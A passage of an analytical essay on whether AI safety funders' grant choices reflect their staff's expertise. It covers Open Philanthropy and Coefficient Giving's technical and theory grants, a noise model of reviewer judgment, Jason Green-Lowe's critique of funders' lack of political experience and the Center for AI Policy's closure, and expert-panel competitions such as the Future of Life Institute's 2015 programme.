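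Before Mendel arrived, the team's grants did not much resemble Nadeau's research. An outside tally made two months before the end of 2024 counted about two-thirds of the $28 million in technical grants listed for that year as funding for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do. Most of those evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals, which seems to have shaped the year's spending more than any staff member's training did. The list was incomplete, and the person who made the tally sorted most grants by their titles.

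Open Philanthropy's February 2025 call, *Request for Proposals*, was much broader. It offered roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, and the team encouraged even researchers who had barely thought about safety to apply. The team listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and warned that it would have a high bar for three others.

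| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking AI systems to find and fix weaknesses | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as deceiving human judges | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Looking inside the network | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicting behaviour from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conceptual work and new ideas for controlling superintelligence | 2 | 0 | 2 |

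Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and did not claim that these areas were the most important. This is the most direct support any of the funders has given for the staff-expertise argument. But the statement is about branches of AI research, in which the staff had far more training than in law or history.

The first and third groups, which cover robustness and interpretability, contain 12 of the 21 areas. These subjects closely match Nadeau's and Mendel's research. But both were already large branches of AI safety, and the team had consulted technical advisors, so a differently trained team might have listed them too.

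The team's favourite areas fit this pattern less well. Nadeau and Mendel had both worked on interpretability, yet only one of the seven areas in the interpretability group was a favourite. In the call, the team wrote that interpretability had so far had few practical uses, and it wanted alternatives to the most widely studied method. The staff's familiarity with interpretability may have helped get it onto the list, but they may also have known it well enough to be critical of it, like the medical researchers who gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work.

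No breakdown of the call's grants by research area appears to be public, but grantees have announced some academic grants. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years for a team led by Poupart, and the ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving* reports $1 million for Maksym Andriushchenko's research. Both grants concern the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), which Open Philanthropy's team had emphasised in the call. Both also went to academics, the group Cotra had not had time to get to know in 2023.

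### The complaint about theory

Some alignment researchers think Open Philanthropy neglected mathematical and philosophical work. As they understand its strategy, the funder hopes to make AI systems of roughly human ability safe enough to help solve the rest of the alignment problem. They object that people can't safely delegate a problem they can't state precisely, and that stating it will take mathematics and philosophy. They suspect that Open Philanthropy favors experiments because results come quickly and people without a deep understanding of alignment can assess them. Because Open Philanthropy is the largest funder, its preferences also determine which jobs exist, so people who would rather do theory end up running experiments that they think won't matter.

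If these critics are right, even theorists find theory hard to judge. In the noise model, a machine learning researcher might judge an experimental proposal with a noise of 0.5 and a theoretical one with a noise of 2, while a theorist might judge the theoretical one with a noise of 1.5. Hiring the theorist would reduce theory's disadvantage but not remove it.

Experiments aren't obviously easier to judge, however. In 2023 Cotra's list of unanswered questions included how to tell whether an interpretability technique is promising. Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on alignment theory, argues that theorists have more ways to check their results than researchers who try to raise a score on a test. Anyone with the right training can check a proof, for instance. Although the professors who read MIRI's papers in 2016 could check the proofs, they couldn't say whether the theorems would make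 AI safer, and a grantmaker has to judge both.

In the call, the team said it wanted projects that studied large language models or could plausibly teach researchers something about them. It thought AI systems might automate most of the tasks of today's knowledge workers within a few years, and it wanted safety methods ready in case they did. These reasons had nothing to do with what the team's staff could judge, and someone with a doctorate in logic could hold the same view.

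The team also agreed with its critics on many points. It doubted that existing methods would work on systems far more capable than people, and thought the solution would require a more principled theory of how AI systems behave. It acknowledged that such research often takes decades to become useful, but thought there might still be time if AI progress slowed or AI assistants sped up the research. One of its favourite areas was fairly theoretical work on ways to estimate, from a network's structure, the chance of misbehaviour too rare to show up in ordinary tests.

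But the team applied the high bar to conceptual research, entirely new approaches to superintelligence, and designs for more transparent AI systems. It explained that reasoning well about the risks of very advanced AI is extremely difficult. That is a fair reason for caution, but a high bar does the most damage where judgment is least reliable. In the noise model, raising the bar from 1 to 1.5 cuts the share of proposals that pass from 13 to about 5 percent in a familiar field, and from 1.3 to 0.04 percent in an unfamiliar one. A funder that sets a high bar because a subject is hard to judge may end up rejecting almost all work on it, including the good work.

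Theorists who could have changed the team's view may also have been reluctant to join it. In 2023 Cotra advertised a job for a specialist in one branch of the field, and gave alignment theory as an example. In the comments, an independent researcher who shared MIRI's view of the alignment problem wrote that the idea of applying made them feel helpless. The researcher expected neither the team nor Open Philanthropy's leaders to agree with that view, and doubted that taking the job would make any difference. If other theorists felt the same way, advertising would not have been enough to recruit one. However, this researcher was worried about being overruled, and leaders who understood the theory perfectly could still have rejected it.

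### A large bet on theory

In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, about as much as the funder's technical team had granted in all of 2025. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the funder's biggest technical safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The nonprofit plans to use AI systems to speed up both alignment theory and rigorous experiments.

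Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post to work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn. Most of the other founders came from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, the research group where Murfet worked.

Coefficient Giving then approved $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal that July, was setting it up. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers.

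A change in the staff's training doesn't easily explain these grants. Mendel already had a master's in mathematics when the team drew up the 2025 call. According to Coefficient Giving's short biography, *Matt MacDermott*, MacDermott joined in January 2026 with a doctorate in computer science and experience at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. The biography doesn't state whether his research was theoretical, but even if it was, hiring him is unlikely to explain $170 million in grants.

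AI systems had changed more than the staff had. Resolution argues that the best systems can now make real progress on theory, which would answer the worry that theoretical research takes decades. Coefficient Giving also had far more money, which would lower its bar for funding, and in the noise model a lower bar helps unfamiliar fields most. Both explanations count against the idea that a funder neglects theory until it hires theorists.

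A defender of the staff-expertise argument could reply that Coefficient Giving judged the people rather than the mathematics. Recognising a Fields Medal or a senior government post takes no mathematical training. The funder approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after their first conversation and confirmed Resolution's within six weeks, and staff without the background could not have learned much advanced mathematics in that time. An equally good plan from an unknown mathematician would better test whether staff can judge such work.

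The grants let theorists choose other theorists. Tsimerman's institute can select its visiting professors, and Resolution has a small budget for alignment research elsewhere. This arrangement gets around the staff's lack of knowledge, but the theorists might favour their own branch of the subject. Someone working on agent foundations may find an expert in learning theory no easier to persuade than an experimenter.

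### Too few people, or too few kinds

A team can have too few people or too narrow a range of expertise, and either shortage can produce the same pattern of grants. Suppose a funder receives 40 proposals for experiments and 20 for theory, all worth investigating. A grantmaker trained in machine learning needs 20 hours to investigate an experiment and 60 for a theoretical project, and a theorist needs the reverse. Each has 1,000 hours and starts with the proposals they can investigate fastest.

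| Team | Experiments investigated | Theory projects investigated | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine learning specialist | 40 of 40 | 3 of 20 | 20 |
| Two machine learning specialists | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| One theorist | 10 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| One of each | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 800 |

In this example, hiring a second machine learning specialist with the same training as the first would give the funder enough time to judge theory, which it seems unable to do with only one. Hiring a theorist instead would also provide enough time, with 800 hours to spare, so variety still matters. The example assumes that a machine learning specialist can understand the theory in 60 hours. If no amount of time would be enough, only the theorist could help.

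Coefficient Giving has tried to use staff time to build knowledge. It takes on MATS trainees as junior grantmakers, whose work can include drafting part of a future call for proposals after reading the literature and interviewing outside experts. But nobody has been able to observe what the technical team would fund if it had enough time, because its budget kept growing faster than its staff.

Muehlhauser's 2026 appeal for applicants, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, shows that the shortage affected the governance team too. He expected Coefficient Giving to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures alone, whereas the official hiring notice gave that figure for AI and biological risks combined. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

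Muehlhauser listed projects he thought someone should start, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and specialised outside auditors. His team had closed its open call to free time for such work, because finding a founder and helping to set up an organisation take far more staff time per dollar than assessing an application or renewing a grant. One commenter doubted that the extra work was worthwhile and wanted evidence that this kind of active grantmaking succeeds. Muehlhauser's own evidence was that much of the team's success had come from people outside its immediate networks, who had built large new organisations.

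A legal historian looking for an application form can't tell whether a call closed for lack of time or because the staff couldn't judge legal history, and the effect on the historian may be the same either way.

Muehlhauser extended the hiring round's deadline because too few people had applied, but Coefficient Giving eventually received more than 1,500 applications. It rejected most of them at the first stage, according to an email one commenter posted. Muehlhauser said the organisation often hires fewer people than planned because it won't take anyone below its standard and its managers have little time to train people. Commenters suggested hiring more managers, or accepting slightly weaker candidates instead of leaving millions of dollars unspent.

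Coefficient Giving was therefore short of people who met its standard, and that standard also affected the kinds of people it hired. The round's job-board listing, *Grantmakers & Senior Generalists, Global Catastrophic Risks*, did not require technical expertise. But in its rejection email, the funder explained that the strongest candidates knew AI safety, biosecurity or a related field and were comfortable thinking in terms of expected value. These are reasonable criteria for a grantmaker, but they favour people who already think as the staff do, and a good historian of technology might fail both. For the technical team's own round in late 2025, the funder wanted people who could judge whether a technical proposal was feasible and new, and it paid more to those with a strong background in AI research.

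One commenter on Muehlhauser's appeal claimed to be qualified to make grants in human intelligence amplification (making people more intelligent), which some AI safety researchers consider a high priority. The commenter had asked a couple of people whether it was worth applying and heard nothing back. Coefficient Giving may not have been interested in the field, or nobody may have had time to reply.

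## The Center for AI Policy and the shortage of political experience among grantmakers

In seven essays published in 2025, Jason Green-Lowe made the fullest case that grantmakers' backgrounds distort AI safety funding. He was also a rejected applicant who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for binding safety laws and was about to run out of money. His index to the series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, describes the first essay as partly a fundraiser.

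Green-Lowe's complaint differs from the one in *Doing EA Better* because it is about funders preferring research to advocacy, not one academic discipline to another. In his account, funders favour law professors who write about AI liability as well as computer scientists, and they neglect lobbyists, whatever those lobbyists studied at university. His essays therefore support the staff-expertise argument only if lobbying is a skill that people without experience of it judge badly. Green-Lowe thought it was, and despite his degrees in political science and law, he deferred to colleagues who had spent a decade or more on Capitol Hill.

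### A group that lost its donors

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By January 2025 it had ten staff. Its main proposal was a law requiring private audits of the most advanced AI systems, with a small government office that could block a release if the audit was inadequate. Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed.

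In 2024 several donors wrote the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe found recruiting staff much harder than paying for them. The next year CAIP's funding fell by more than half. It needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and Scott Alexander all turned it down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it earlier, but CAIP did not raise enough money and stopped operating that year.

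Green-Lowe's explanation doesn't easily account for CAIP's sudden fall, because nothing suggests that funders' staff knew less about politics in 2025 than in 2024. Their backgrounds could still explain why advocacy groups in general found it hard to raise money.

### Counting the grantmakers

Green-Lowe took a census of the people who appeared to work on AI safety grants at the five funders, using their LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies. He concentrated on AI governance staff where he could tell who did what. He left out recommenders whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not name.

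Green-Lowe counted people as political experts only if they had several years of full-time work in politics or government, including at least one job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position. He didn't count research on AI policy, even at a Washington think tank. He treated people with unclear records, or with about two to four years of advocacy, as "close calls" and counted each as half an expert. He counted people with about a year of internships and side projects as 15 percent of an expert.

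| Group | Number | Equivalent political experts | Equivalent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear political expert | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Close calls | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidental political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mainly research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

Three of the ten people with incidental experience had also done a good deal of research, so each counts as half a researcher. Dividing 19 by 5 gives 3.8 researchers for every political expert.

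Some of these choices are debatable. The close calls include jobs at Longview that nobody had yet filled. The research group includes a few recent graduates, because Green-Lowe thought university had shaped most of their experience, though a 23-year-old who has just left university may have no more loyalty to research than to politics. Other reasonable weights give very different ratios:

| Weights | Political experts | Researchers | Researchers per expert |
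|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Only the clear cases count | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Close calls are researchers, not experts | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Incidental experience adds no expertise | 3.5 | 19 | 5.4 |
| Close calls are experts, not researchers | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| As in the row above, and incidental experience counts half | 11 | 16.5 | 1.5 |

Researchers outnumber political experts in every row, so the shortage doesn't depend on Green-Lowe's weights, but the figure of 3.8 does. The census also doesn't record who handles which grants. A funder with one former lobbyist could give that person every advocacy application, which would make the other staff's inexperience matter less. Green-Lowe answered that one or two experts cannot evaluate a whole field of advocacy proposals.

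### Two similar ratios

Green-Lowe had already estimated how many people work on research and advocacy in U.S. AI governance. He used public websites and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He then adjusted for researchers who also do some advocacy, which lowered the ratio to just under three.

This ratio also depends on whom he included. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to leave the field. Counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio from 3.6 to 3.1. He also left out three British research organisations, with 64 staff in total, though he thought most of their work also applied to the United States. Including them would raise the ratio to 4.8.

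Grantmaking teams had about four researchers for every political expert, and Green-Lowe wrote that they had funded about three research grants for every advocacy grant. He thought the similarity between the two ratios was a promising clue. But his estimate of the second ratio counts people, not grants or dollars, and some of those people work for organisations with other sources of money. Advocacy looks much smaller when measured in dollars. A former colleague of his at CAIP put direct advocacy at perhaps $20 million a year out of about $800 million for AI safety as a whole, or 2.5 percent, and thought the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent. That share isn't directly comparable with a ratio for governance alone, because the $800 million includes technical research.

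Even a perfect match between the two ratios would be weak evidence of bias, because grantmakers who favour people like themselves would not necessarily produce one. A team with four researchers to every lobbyist might fund only research if it decides by majority, but might split its money four to one if each member has a separate budget.

The match could also arise without any bias. Funders hire many of their staff from the field they fund, and a funder that hired at random from a field with 3.6 researchers per advocate would have roughly that ratio on its staff. Or a funder's leaders may have decided early on that research should come first, and hired and funded accordingly.

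A comparison between the five funders would be more informative, and the little evidence available supports Green-Lowe's argument. He judged the Survival and Flourishing Fund to have more political expertise than most of the others, and it has supported several lobbying organisations, while the Long-Term Future Fund appears to have supported none. But much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who has also backed groups that want to slow AI development. His views, rather than the recommenders' expertise, could explain the difference.

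### How much advocacy would be right?

Green-Lowe is one of the few critics to propose a benchmark for how to divide money. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a crew of 1,000 builders much more productive but is nearly useless in a crew of two, which would get more done if both people built. In his view, AI governance researchers help mainly by giving advocates better proposals, so a field with few advocates should not have many researchers.

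Green-Lowe supported this with eleven policy ideas that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail. He also cited a bill to fund better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which terrorists could use to make a biological weapon. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the bill, which he considered fairly uncontroversial.

As a simple model of this comparison, suppose the field's effect equals the number of advocates multiplied by (1 + k × the number of researchers), where k is how much each researcher improves the advocates' work. For a fixed total number of people, the best split never has more researchers than advocates, however large k is.

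But the formula assumes that twice as many advocates achieve twice as much. Green-Lowe guessed that a typical congressional staffer has 20 or 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a tenth advocate may mostly repeat what the first nine have told the same person. If it takes four times as many advocates to double the effect, the best ratio can approach two researchers per advocate, which is still well below 3.6. Green-Lowe therefore has a reasonable case that the field had too few advocates, provided that research has its effect through them. The case is weaker if officials and AI companies also act on the research without a lobbyist's help.

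Green-Lowe then reasoned by elimination. He thought he had ruled out every objective reason for funding more research than advocacy, and concluded that the preference must come from the grantmakers' personalities and relationships. His argument works only if his list was complete, but the funders had some reasons he did not accept.

### Advice from Washington

Most of the five funders consult people with political experience at least occasionally, but Green-Lowe had two objections to how they do it.

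The first was that many of the advisers were junior. Based on private conversations, he believed that some were first-time congressional fellows who had only recently moved to Washington. Such people may not hear powerful officials speak candidly, and an adviser who has only seen divided government may misjudge what Congress will do when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. Few senior political advocates have ties to effective altruism, so grantmakers are more likely to be friends with junior ones.

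Green-Lowe's second objection was that nobody has to follow the advice. A funder can gain credit for consulting experts even if it ignores them, and he knew of no rule requiring staff to record why they rejected an expert's view. A grantmaker who sides with an adviser against a manager may damage a career or a friendship, but faces no penalty for ignoring the adviser. Green-Lowe therefore wanted political experts on the staff, where colleagues would have to deal with them every day.

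In the noise model, junior advisers are still well worth consulting. Suppose a judge with a noise of 2 has three advisers who each have a noise of 1.5. If the judge ignores them, 1.3 percent of proposals pass. If the judge consults them and they make independent mistakes, the share rises to about 10 percent. It rises to about 6 percent even if they all make the same mistake, perhaps because they know the same people and arrived in the same year. Green-Lowe's second objection is therefore the more serious one.

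The best-documented example fits his first objection better. A Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender told CAIP that he or she was not a Washington insider and was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". The recommender did follow advice, but the comment did not make clear how senior the advisers were or whether they worked for groups competing for the same money. CAIP could respond only in the one round of follow-up questions the fund allowed.

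### Points on a scoresheet

Green-Lowe also wanted funders to adopt scoring rubrics, which list what a funder values and how many points each item is worth. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, and federal law required those competitions to use rubrics. A programme that moved people quickly into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored the items that were harder to measure, and everyone could see the results.

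He would let grantmakers at AI safety funders overrule the points total if they first wrote down why it was misleading. But scoring would still make staff decide what mattered before they saw who had applied, and an evaluator who wanted to favour a friend would have to write something false on the form.

In its call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy listed six considerations: the project's theory of change (how its activities would reduce the risk), track record, strategic judgment, risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. It did not weight them and said it would assess applications "holistically". Green-Lowe could match only three of the six to anything in the rejection letter he received, and those matches were uncertain. He estimated that spending $600,000 a year on designing and explaining rubrics would equal about half a percent of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI governance.

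One grantmaker objected that applicants would game the scores. If advocates earned points for meetings with Congress, they could arrange hundreds with staff who have no influence over AI policy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people are rewarded for raising it. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could add points for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding items until cheating became harder than doing the work. He gave the example of restaurant owners, who know what food inspectors check but still find it easiest to pass by cleaning the kitchen.

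His examples are easier to score than lobbying, though. A clean kitchen makes food safer, and an occupied bed means someone is sleeping indoors, but a meeting with a congressional office may achieve nothing. CAIP's 406 meetings cost roughly $2 million, or about $4,900 each. Whether that is good value depends on who attended and whether they later did anything differently, and a person with no political experience would struggle to score either. Green-Lowe wrote that there is very little feedback in AI governance about which grants succeed. A rubric would therefore make grantmakers more consistent but wouldn't give them the knowledge they lack.

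The staff who write a scoring rubric also decide what earns points. The six subject areas in Open Philanthropy's call included law, so the team was inviting work from a discipline that critics thought it neglected. But the areas mostly covered analysis or "developing and vetting" policies, and none was devoted to lobbying. For research projects, the team generally preferred applicants at established research institutions. The same staff might well have written a scoresheet that research groups could pass more easily than lobbyists. Green-Lowe still thought a published scoresheet would be an improvement, because outsiders could see the weights and argue with them.

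### The funders' reasons

Open Philanthropy explained its rejection in a short email. It praised CAIP's thinking on policy and acknowledged the group's progress with policymakers, but concluded that CAIP's impact did not clear the "especially high bar" for organisations of its legal type. It added that the field now had several excellent advocacy groups and too few donors to support them all.

CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Donors can't deduct gifts to such groups. Under the rules that took effect in 2026, a donor in the top bracket who gives $1 million to a charity can save close to $350,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs about $650,000. A lobbying group would have to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be equally attractive to that donor. Many foundations can't fund lobbying groups at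 all, and neither can many of the accounts and matching schemes through which people give to charity.

This is a real reason for a higher bar, unrelated to the staff's experience, but it can't be the whole explanation. Some advocacy groups are ordinary charities, including PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. One experienced donor argued in 2026 that nearly all of these charities were also short of money, and concluded that most large funders simply disliked advocacy about extreme risks.

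Funders also worried that a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. A poor research paper, by contrast, usually wastes only the money spent on it. Green-Lowe's former colleague took these worries seriously but thought AI would become a political issue with or without safety advocates.

In the rest of its email, Open Philanthropy said it thought CAIP was good at working out detailed policies but doubted its "political aptitudes", and found its lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. Green-Lowe asked how grantmakers with so little political experience could judge this. The email fits his theory, since Open Philanthropy admired the part of CAIP's work that most resembles research. But it would also fit if CAIP really was better at writing policy than at lobbying.

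The former colleague's account gives some support to the second reading. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding team members left early. Several people who knew the funders blamed CAIP's failings more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the colleague came to give those failings more weight. Nobody the colleague spoke to thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

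A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had previously worked at CAIP. He told Green-Lowe that he found political advocacy in general unpromising and that the group wasn't getting the results he looked for. He offered more than once to write up his objections but never did. His example suggests that first-hand experience of advocacy doesn't necessarily make a grantmaker more willing to fund it, although he had spent only a short time in politics and also had a research background.

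Another manager at the same fund worried that CAIP would play down the danger of extinction to gain influence in Washington. This objection concerns the group's message and strategy, and a veteran lobbyist might share it or consider it naive.

After the first essay appeared, one forum member warned other donors to be careful when every large funder has passed on a group. The member argued that those funders may know something they can't publish, because they have strong reasons to keep criticism of an applicant private. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted a specific criticism if anyone had made one. Another reader suggested that CAIP had raised money easily while donors knew and trusted one of its founders, and that donors lost confidence when that founder left. Green-Lowe later agreed that this was the most important part of the story, though he thought the funders had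 given the departure far too much weight.

If he was right about that, the main cause was that the funders relied on what a trusted insider seemed to think, not that researchers failed to understand lobbying. Generalists often rely on insiders in this way when they can't judge the work themselves. A research group that lost a well-known founder might have suffered in the same way.

### Why funders don't simply hire lobbyists

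Green-Lowe wanted the funders to hire at least ten more people with political experience and ten more who had made grants at mainstream foundations. He thought June 2025 was an excellent time to look because Washington was full of Democrats whose party had lost power, moderate Republicans who didn't fit in with the new administration, and civil servants who had lost their jobs. If the funders lacked the time to recruit, he suggested, they could pay headhunters.

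Oliver Habryka of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that very few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers, though many will advise a fund or work about ten hours a week. But assessing a part-timer's judgment takes as long as assessing a full-timer's, and part-timers work about a quarter of the hours and tend to leave sooner. He also said nonprofits find it hard to pay competitive salaries because people are quick to suspect self-dealing.

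Habryka also thought it was too much to expect Open Philanthropy to have political veterans on its core teams. Those teams had about ten people in total, and the organisation already had to select them for many other qualities. It had helped set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington policy institute, and regularly talked to people at the research organisation RAND. Habryka compared this with his own nonprofit, which runs a conference venue. He has to hire people who understand construction and zoning, but putting one of them on his core team would be hugely disruptive.

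The comparison holds only if the core team can tell good advice from bad. Habryka will eventually learn from a building inspector whether his contractor understood the rules, but grantmakers may wait years to learn whether an adviser understood Congress, and they may never find out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND also employ mostly researchers, so talking to them does not fully answer a complaint about missing advocates.

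Green-Lowe asked whether the fund was making its search harder than necessary by expecting new grantmakers to already know technical AI safety. Staff from ordinary foundations could check budgets, management and performance targets, while part-time specialists judged the research. He also asked whether 40 hours of recruiting would produce 100 hours of useful grantmaking or only 20. If it were 20, Habryka would have a good reason not to hire. Coefficient Giving's 2026 hiring round drew plenty of applicants, but the funder rejected most of them at the first stage, which fits Habryka's view that few are suitable.

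### The policy specialists arrive

Open Philanthropy began recruiting people with political experience before Green-Lowe published his essays. Melanie Harris joined in April 2025, shortly after the final decision on CAIP. According to Open Philanthropy's page *Melanie Harris*, she had worked in the U.S. government for more than seven years, including at the White House budget office, the Defense Department and the House Armed Services Committee. She also worked in government relations for Amazon's cloud business and the lobbying firm Invariant. Her degrees are in psychology and international relations. Green-Lowe praised the appointment and called her a genuine political expert, but he thought one such person was far too few.

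That October Open Philanthropy looked for another with *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* (2025), an advertisement on the job board of the Public Affairs Council, an association for people who work in lobbying and public affairs. It also posted a version titled *(Senior) Policy Advisor* on Daybook, a Washington job site. Green-Lowe had recommended both sites in June, but they are obvious places to look for such people, so this doesn't prove that he influenced the search. The starting package was about $184,000, or $225,000 for a senior adviser, who might report to Harris. At those rates, Habryka's worry about uncompetitive pay seems to apply less to Open Philanthropy than to smaller funds.

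Coefficient Giving lists Melanie Harris as a senior policy advisor on AI governance (*Melanie Harris*). In an undated advertisement for a policy adviser or senior policy adviser, Open Philanthropy sought an experienced professional to lead its "engagement and advocacy work" on American AI policy. The role was on a nine-person governance team that aimed to distribute more than $150 million a year. An adviser can correct a colleague's misreading of Congress, but Harris's title doesn't show how much say she has over grants. Coefficient Giving went further in 2026 with its new head of U.S. policy work.

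The public record up to early 2026 shows no clear rise in funding for advocacy after these appointments, as would be expected if a lack of political experience had been holding it back. A donor who searched the 158 AI grants that Coefficient Giving had listed for 2025 found three for policy work, all to charities or projects that charities hosted. A reader pointed out that the search had missed at least five more, all apparently to charities, including one to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The only notable grant to a lobbying organisation that the donor found was $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group with a broad AI agenda. Open Philanthropy had made that grant in August 2024, eight months before Harris arrived.

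This test is inconclusive because funders may leave politically sensitive grants off their public lists, a new adviser needs time to find good groups, and the tax rules stayed much the same. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was meanwhile moving the other way. According to Green-Lowe, it announced in 2025 that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, although he considered it more politically experienced than most of the other funders.

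According to the donor's figures, no AI safety group of this type spent more than $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent more than $100 million. Anthropic, itself an AI company, then gave $20 million to a new bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

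## Grant competitions judged by expert panels

The follow-up to *Doing EA Better* proposed that AI safety funders copy the U.S. National Institutes of Health and let outside scientists score applications. Three competitions have come close to this model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit then run by volunteers, held the first in 2015. The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) opened the second in 2023, partly with Open Philanthropy's money. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the third, the Alignment Project, in 2025.

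Judges from more disciplines might spread the money more widely, but the funder's staff still write the call for proposals, advertise it and pick the judges. A discipline can be left out at any of these steps, before a panel meets.

### The 2015 competition, from call to award

Elon Musk gave $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's programme. On the day of the announcement, CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, wrote that most of the money would go to technical AI research. So the donor and the organisers had settled the rough balance between fields before anyone applied.

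The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited proposals from several disciplines. The organisers expected to spend very roughly 50 percent on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics together, and 15 percent on education, depending on the number and quality of applications. They suggested questions outside computer science, such as who should be liable for harm done by autonomous systems and how a society with few jobs could flourish. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject.

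Law professors also had to hear about the competition before they could apply. Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, ran a notice that listed law, ethics and economics among the eligible fields, but few lawyers read the magazine. First proposals were due on 1 March, about six weeks after Musk's gift, and the short deadline favoured people who already had an idea. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy they weren't sure what kinds of research were eligible.

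A panel chosen by the organisers then had about three weeks to read almost 300 proposals, most of them 300 to 500 words long. Dario Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, sat on the panel and argued for 11 proposals. Ten advanced, and at least four of those won grants. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff wrote that the proposals would probably have failed in the first round without him. If they were right, about a ninth of the eventual winners would not have won without one reviewer's support. A borderline proposal in law also needed a panel member who could argue for it. Some applicants were worried about who was on the panel, though the update doesn't give their reasons.

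Finalists wrote proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a research centre. Outside experts reviewed these, and a panel of "scientists in the relevant fields" ranked them all in a single list. On the advice of the first-round reviewers, the organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win, and they capped overhead costs at 15 percent. Open Philanthropy reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the rounds. It thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed, and might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Deep learning, the field known to have lost ground, is a branch of computer science, and its losses may have come largely from withdrawals rather than rejection by a panel.

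Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy counted six of the 37 projects, or 16 percent, as related to policy or strategy, but did not explain how it sorted them. The winners included a Stanford study of AI's economic effects, a project on human control of weapons and a new Oxford-Cambridge policy centre, and a different sorting rule could move some of these in or out of the six. The count also ignores differences in grant size. The call offered centres between $500,000 and $1.5 million, so the policy centre alone could have received 7 to 21 percent of the money. Policy may well have received the fifth of the funding that the organisers expected.

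Open Philanthropy's staff thought they would probably not have funded any of the six. They picked out 13 other projects that seemed especially useful or that they might have funded directly. This is the nearest thing on record to a panel and a funder's staff judging the same AI safety proposals, and the panel supported more policy work. But the staff had reviewed the six only briefly and said they had little confidence in their judgment. They also thought some of the six would have gone ahead without the competition, which is a reason not to fund a project however good it is.

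### A competition inside a computing directorate

The NSF's computing directorate and three of its divisions issued *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) jointly with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. They wanted basic research on machine learning systems that stay safe in extreme conditions, and on ways to detect when a system behaves abnormally. Under the NSF's usual procedure, program officers choose outside scientists to review the proposals and make a recommendation after reading the reviews. Because the subject was engineering, the reviewers could be excellent without including any lawyers or economists.

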